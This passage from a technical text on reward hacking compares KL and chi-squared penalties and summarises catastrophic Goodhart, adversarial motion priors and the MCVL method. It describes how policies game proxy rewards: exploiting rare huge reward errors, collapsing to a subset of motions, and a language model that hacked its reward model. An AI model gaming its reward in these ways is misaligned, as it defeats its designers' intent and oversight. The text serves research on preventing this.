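Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this definition ignores harmless inversions and lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong in states the reference policy never visits. However, whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. A robot that shuffles along is hacking if the reference policy walks well, but not if the reference policy keeps falling over.

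The definition leads to a lower bound on the true improvement. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be a new policy's gains over the reference, each divided by the standard deviation of its reward. If the new policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

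The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ is from the reference policy's, $\mu_0$. Dividing by $\mu_0$ increases the penalty for visiting states that the reference policy rarely visits. The factor $1-r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

The proof treats that unexplained part as an error. Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has variance $1-r^2$. When the policy changes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the average error to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

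This suggests training the policy to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy under this objective scores at least as well as the reference. The bound then guarantees that the best policy's true return is no lower than the reference's.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

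Developers of language models usually apply a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Holding a policy near known behaviour may not prevent harm, because small differences can add up. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

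Laidlaw and colleagues construct a four-state system that shows the problem exactly. The table gives one numerical case, with a discount factor of 0.99. The policy's only real choice is whether to stay in state C or move permanently to state D. The reference policy moves with 1 percent probability per step, and the new policy with 2 percent.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time under reference (%) | Time under new policy (%) |
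|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.5, and both returns are zero. The new policy raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount. The chi-squared penalty, at the weight the theorem recommends, is 0.144, which is larger than the proxy gain, so the change lowers the penalised objective. The KL penalty on actions averages only 0.0003 per step.

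An engineer could compensate with a KL weight above about 250. But if the discount factor is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the returns hardly change, and the weight must exceed about 2,600. The right weight depends on how long the effects of an action last. More generally, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities, there is an environment where the penalised proxy return rises while the true return falls.

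Applying a KL penalty to occupancy measures instead removes this problem, but it still penalises visits to states that are rare under the reference policy less than chi-squared does. Suppose a new policy spends 1 percent of its time in a state where the reference policy spends a thousandth as much. That state adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence and about 10 to the chi-squared divergence.

### Results in control tasks

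Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a large neural policy directly. In each round of training, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore collect episodes from both policies and train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell them apart. Its output $d(s,a)$ estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$, and PPO then trains the policy on the adjusted reward

$$R'(s,a) = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

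They tested this on a language model and in three of Pan and colleagues' settings: traffic, insulin and the epidemic. In the insulin task they swapped the roles of the rewards, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. The reference policy for traffic imitated a standard model of human driving, the one for insulin imitated a tuned insulin controller, and the one for the epidemic imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.

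The table shows the median true return over five random seeds, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin returns are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
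| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

All the penalties prevented the collapse, but some allowed more improvement than others. In the insulin task, the action penalties gave no improvement over the reference, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed about 86 percent of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic task, the same penalty closed only about 11 percent of the gap.

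Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared. When the penalty counted only the states visited, not the actions taken there, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the epidemic task (−10.24 against −10.68).

These results also use the best penalty weight, which the experimenters chose by comparing true returns. A designer can't choose it that way, and the weight matters. In the traffic task, a chi-squared weight of 0.00004 gave −1.15, while a weight of 0.00001 gave −54, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the insulin task, the highest weight gave −113, well below the reference. An exact optimiser could not have fallen below the reference at that weight, so approximations in training presumably caused the shortfall.

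For a language model, the reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Each sequence of words leads to a distinct state, so the KL divergence is the same for actions and occupancy, and the only remaining choice is between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. A separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained models won 52 to 54 percent of comparisons across seeds. With the KL penalty, the median was similar, at 51.5 percent, but the model trained with one seed hacked the reward and won only 12 percent. These models are very small by current standards. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge once language models are trained over long conversations or with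 tools.

### A poor reference or a weak correlation

The penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad. If the reference policy never performs the intended behaviour, that behaviour's chi-squared divergence from the reference is infinite. For instance, a reference that only hops would rule out the rolling gait that Sripada and Warrier wanted from their robot.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined a less extreme version of the problem, asking whether any penalty weight $\lambda$ would rank a good policy above both a mediocre reference and a hacking policy. Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the reference, 14 for the good policy and 50 for the hacking policy, and the good and hacking policies incur penalties of $2\lambda$ and $5\lambda$. The good policy beats the reference only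 if $\lambda$ is below 2, and it beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 12, so no weight ranks it above both.

The check covered four grid worlds with ten seeds each, using a reference policy trained in a version of each world that had no opportunity to hack. With a chi-squared penalty and nearly deterministic policies, a suitable penalty weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of the seeds of the four worlds. With more random policies, one existed in every seed of one world and in no seed of the other three. The check compares only three fixed policies, so actual training might still find a fourth that improves on the reference.

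A better reference policy can change the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues used a task similar to the tomato-watering world, one of the four. Their reference was trained on the true reward but took a random action 10 percent of the time. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised its true return from 5.86 to 9.17. Unlike most references designers will have, this one had already learned the task.

A weak correlation causes a different difficulty. The factor $1/r$ in the bound seems to promise larger gains from worse proxies, but $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most

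$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The fraction is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.1. It approaches zero as $r$ does, so a designer who knows nothing about $r$ cannot prove a true improvement, however high the proxy reward. Estimating $r$ requires some judgements of the true reward, for example from people who rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Even a high correlation may not be enough, because for every $r$ below 1 there is a system where some policy improves on the reference under both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

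*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to the unknown true reward by training the policy against an adversarial reward in a max-min problem. It reports better worst-case performance and greater stability than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of the size of the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, while in a heavy-tailed one they are still rare but common enough to matter.

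Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error $X$, and under the reference policy the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. A new policy copies the reference 99.9 percent of the time. In the remaining 0.1 percent, it picks only outcomes with an error above one million. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most

$$0.001 \times \log\left(10^{18}\right) \approx 0.04$$

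but its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. The true reward is unchanged, because the error carries no information about it. By choosing rarer outcomes less often, the policy can push the proxy reward as high as it likes while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

When reward errors have a light tail, a policy cannot gain a large reward from rare errors while keeping the KL divergence small. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, choosing such errors with a small probability $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon t$ to both the reward and the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can raise the true reward of the best policy without limit.

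The chi-squared penalty handles the heavy-tailed example much better. The error has a finite variance, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound should still apply. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is about one million, far more than needed to cancel a gain of 1,000.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, so they did not observe the catastrophe, though it remains possible. They warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors. In robotics, a reward for speed could have such errors if a simulator bug occasionally flings the robot away at enormous speed.

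### Following a recorded motion

A designer without a reference policy may have recordings of the desired behaviour, such as motion-capture data from a person or a dog. *DeepMimic*, the 2018 system for simulated characters, used one clip at a time and rewarded the character for matching it at every moment. The main term compares joint angles:

$$r_{\text{pose}} = \exp\left(-2\sum_j \lVert \hat q_j - q_j\rVert^2\right)$$

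where $\hat q_j$ is the recorded angle of joint $j$ and $q_j$ the character's own. Further terms compare joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. The designer can add a task reward, for example for walking in a given direction.

With the pose term alone, a robot could earn most of the reward by standing still. If a recorded walk swings eight joints back and forth by 0.2 radians each, a robot that stands still in the average pose has a mean squared error of 0.02 per joint, or 0.16 in total, and earns about $e^{-0.32}$, or 73 percent of the maximum. The other terms make standing still less rewarding, because a walking robot's joints and centre of mass keep moving.

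Tracking a recorded motion is a strict prior. Each moment has a single target, so a robot loses reward if a push delays it or if the task requires a longer step than the recorded one. The recording must also be physically possible for the robot, unlike the leg lift that Bora first wrote.

*Adversarial motion priors*, introduced in 2021 for computer animation, relax the schedule. A discriminator $D$ looks at two successive states, $s$ and $s'$, and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the policy. Leaving out a term that keeps $D$ smooth, its loss is

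$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]$$

The policy receives a style reward for transitions that look recorded, which the designer adds to a task reward:

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\tfrac14\big(D(s,s')-1\big)^2\right)$$

The robot can now use any part of the recordings at any time, in whatever order suits the task.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, proposed using such a style reward instead of the many hand-written terms that keep a robot's motion plausible. They learned the reward from a few seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd and combined it with a task reward. The policies worked on a real four-legged robot, used energy efficiently and changed gait naturally with speed.

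Some later work kept the hand-written terms. *Robust Robot Walker* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot to get past low bars, small pits and thin poles that its camera can't reliably detect. It used an adversarial style reward to obtain a natural gait and speed up training, but kept separate terms, including ones for leg energy, joint speed and a speed limit. In simulation, 93 percent of 1,000 robots completed a course with all three kinds of obstacle. The method had several other new parts, so this result is not evidence for the style reward in particular. The study suggests that a style reward can supplement limits on speed and effort without replacing them.

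### How a policy can game the discriminator

This discriminator resembles the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but its reward lies between 0 and 1, so an unfamiliar motion can reduce the robot's reward by at most 1 per step. A hack still earns more total reward than normal walking if the task reward it gains exceeds the style reward it loses. The chi-squared penalty has no upper limit.

The discriminator is also a learned scoring model, like the video models that score robots. Its advantage over a fixed model is that it keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour, so behaviour that fools it becomes an example it is trained to reject.

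One trick partly survives this retraining, which is to reproduce only some of the recorded motions. Researchers who work with adversarial training call this *mode collapse*. To see what it costs, let $p_M$ and $p_\pi$ be the frequencies of a transition in the recordings and in the policy's behaviour. Minimising the loss above gives the ideal discriminator and its style reward:

$$D = \frac{p_M - p_\pi}{p_M + p_\pi}, \qquad r_{\text{style}} = 1 - \left(\frac{p_\pi}{p_M+p_\pi}\right)^2$$

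A policy that matches the recordings perfectly earns 0.75 per step. If half the recordings show trotting and half show galloping, a robot that only trots produces trotting transitions twice as often as they appear in the recordings, and it earns $1-(2/3)^2$, or 0.56. Dropping the gallop lowers the reward by only 0.19 per step, and a slightly higher task reward for trotting could outweigh that loss.

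The reward falls as the policy reproduces fewer of the recorded motions. A robot that reproduces only one of ten equally common motions receives a reward of 0.17. If a tenth of the recordings show a standing dog, a robot that only stands still also receives 0.17.

The ideal discriminator would reward galloping more than trotting, because the policy never gallops. But to learn to gallop in small steps, the robot may have to pass through movements that appear in neither recording and earn almost no reward. The search can therefore fail to reach galloping, and mode collapse can persist.

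A discriminator also can't detect errors in anything its input leaves out. If the commanded speed is missing, trotting receives the same style reward even when the operator has asked for a gallop. Motion capture provides positions and, by calculation, speeds, but not motor torques or the force of each footfall. A robot could therefore reproduce a dog's gait closely while striking the ground hard enough to damage its own legs. Finally, because the style reward is never negative, it can, like a bonus for staying upright, give a policy more total reward for loitering than for reaching a goal that ends the episode.

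### Checking new experience against earlier values

Opryshko and colleagues' method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), uses the learner's earlier estimate of what is valuable to decide which new experiences it may learn from, rather than keeping the policy near a reference.

MCVL works with learners that store each *transition* (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a memory called a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Besides the usual estimate of future return $Q$, the learner has a model $\hat R$ that predicts the reward. When a new transition brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it. It then runs the two resulting policies for $n$ steps from the same starting states and scores them by

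$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

$\hat R$ and $Q$ stay frozen at the learner's current values during scoring. If the copy trained with the transition scores at least as well, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise, the program discards it and restarts the episode.

In one grid world, for example, the agent has learned that moving a box up earns reward. It then steps on a new cell that gives a reward of 5, but collecting this reward repeatedly means moving the box down. The copy that trains on this transition learns to move the box down. The frozen estimate still assigns value to moving the box up, so that copy gets a lower score and the program rejects the transition. In a variant where the extra reward doesn't interfere with the box, the program accepts every transition and the agent learns the best policy.

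If the score $\hat G$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return on average, accepting a transition lowers the forecast policy's true return by at most $2\epsilon$, and the program never rejects a transition that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee covers one transition at a time, so many small losses could still add up, and nothing ensures that $\epsilon$ is small.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, each with a false source of reward.

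| Task | Intended behaviour | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | A cell pays 5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden cell on the way to a goal | Crossing the cell costs nothing when no supervisor is there |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch makes rocks pay 10 |
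| Reacher (robot arm) | Reach a target | Staying in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | Walk forward | Hard contacts at high speed pay a bonus |
| Half-Cheetah | Run forward | A low front end at high speed pays a bonus |

The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. In all seven tasks, with ten seeds each, learners with MCVL ended up performing about as well on the true task as learners trained on the true reward. Training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the three control tasks.

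A simpler method achieved much of the same success. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the early phase and trained on its predictions, with no check on transitions, the learner matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, performance collapsed without the check. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only because the experimenters gave it a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort.

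MCVL depends on an early training phase without hacking. Without one, it did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving, but 300 steps of clean training were enough for it to succeed with every seed. For the grid worlds, the experimenters obtained clean data by building versions without the false reward, which requires knowing where the flaw is. In the three control tasks, random movements provided clean enough data because they rarely triggered the bonuses.

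Many faults in robot rewards don't trigger MCVL's check because the robot encounters them early in training. A robot rewarded for spin earns some of that reward from its first random movements, so the reward model soon learns to predict it. When the robot later begins to rock in place, the rewards match the predictions and the check never runs. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for the boat race. If the reward model has learned that hitting targets is valuable, MCVL will not reject a policy that circles forever to hit them.
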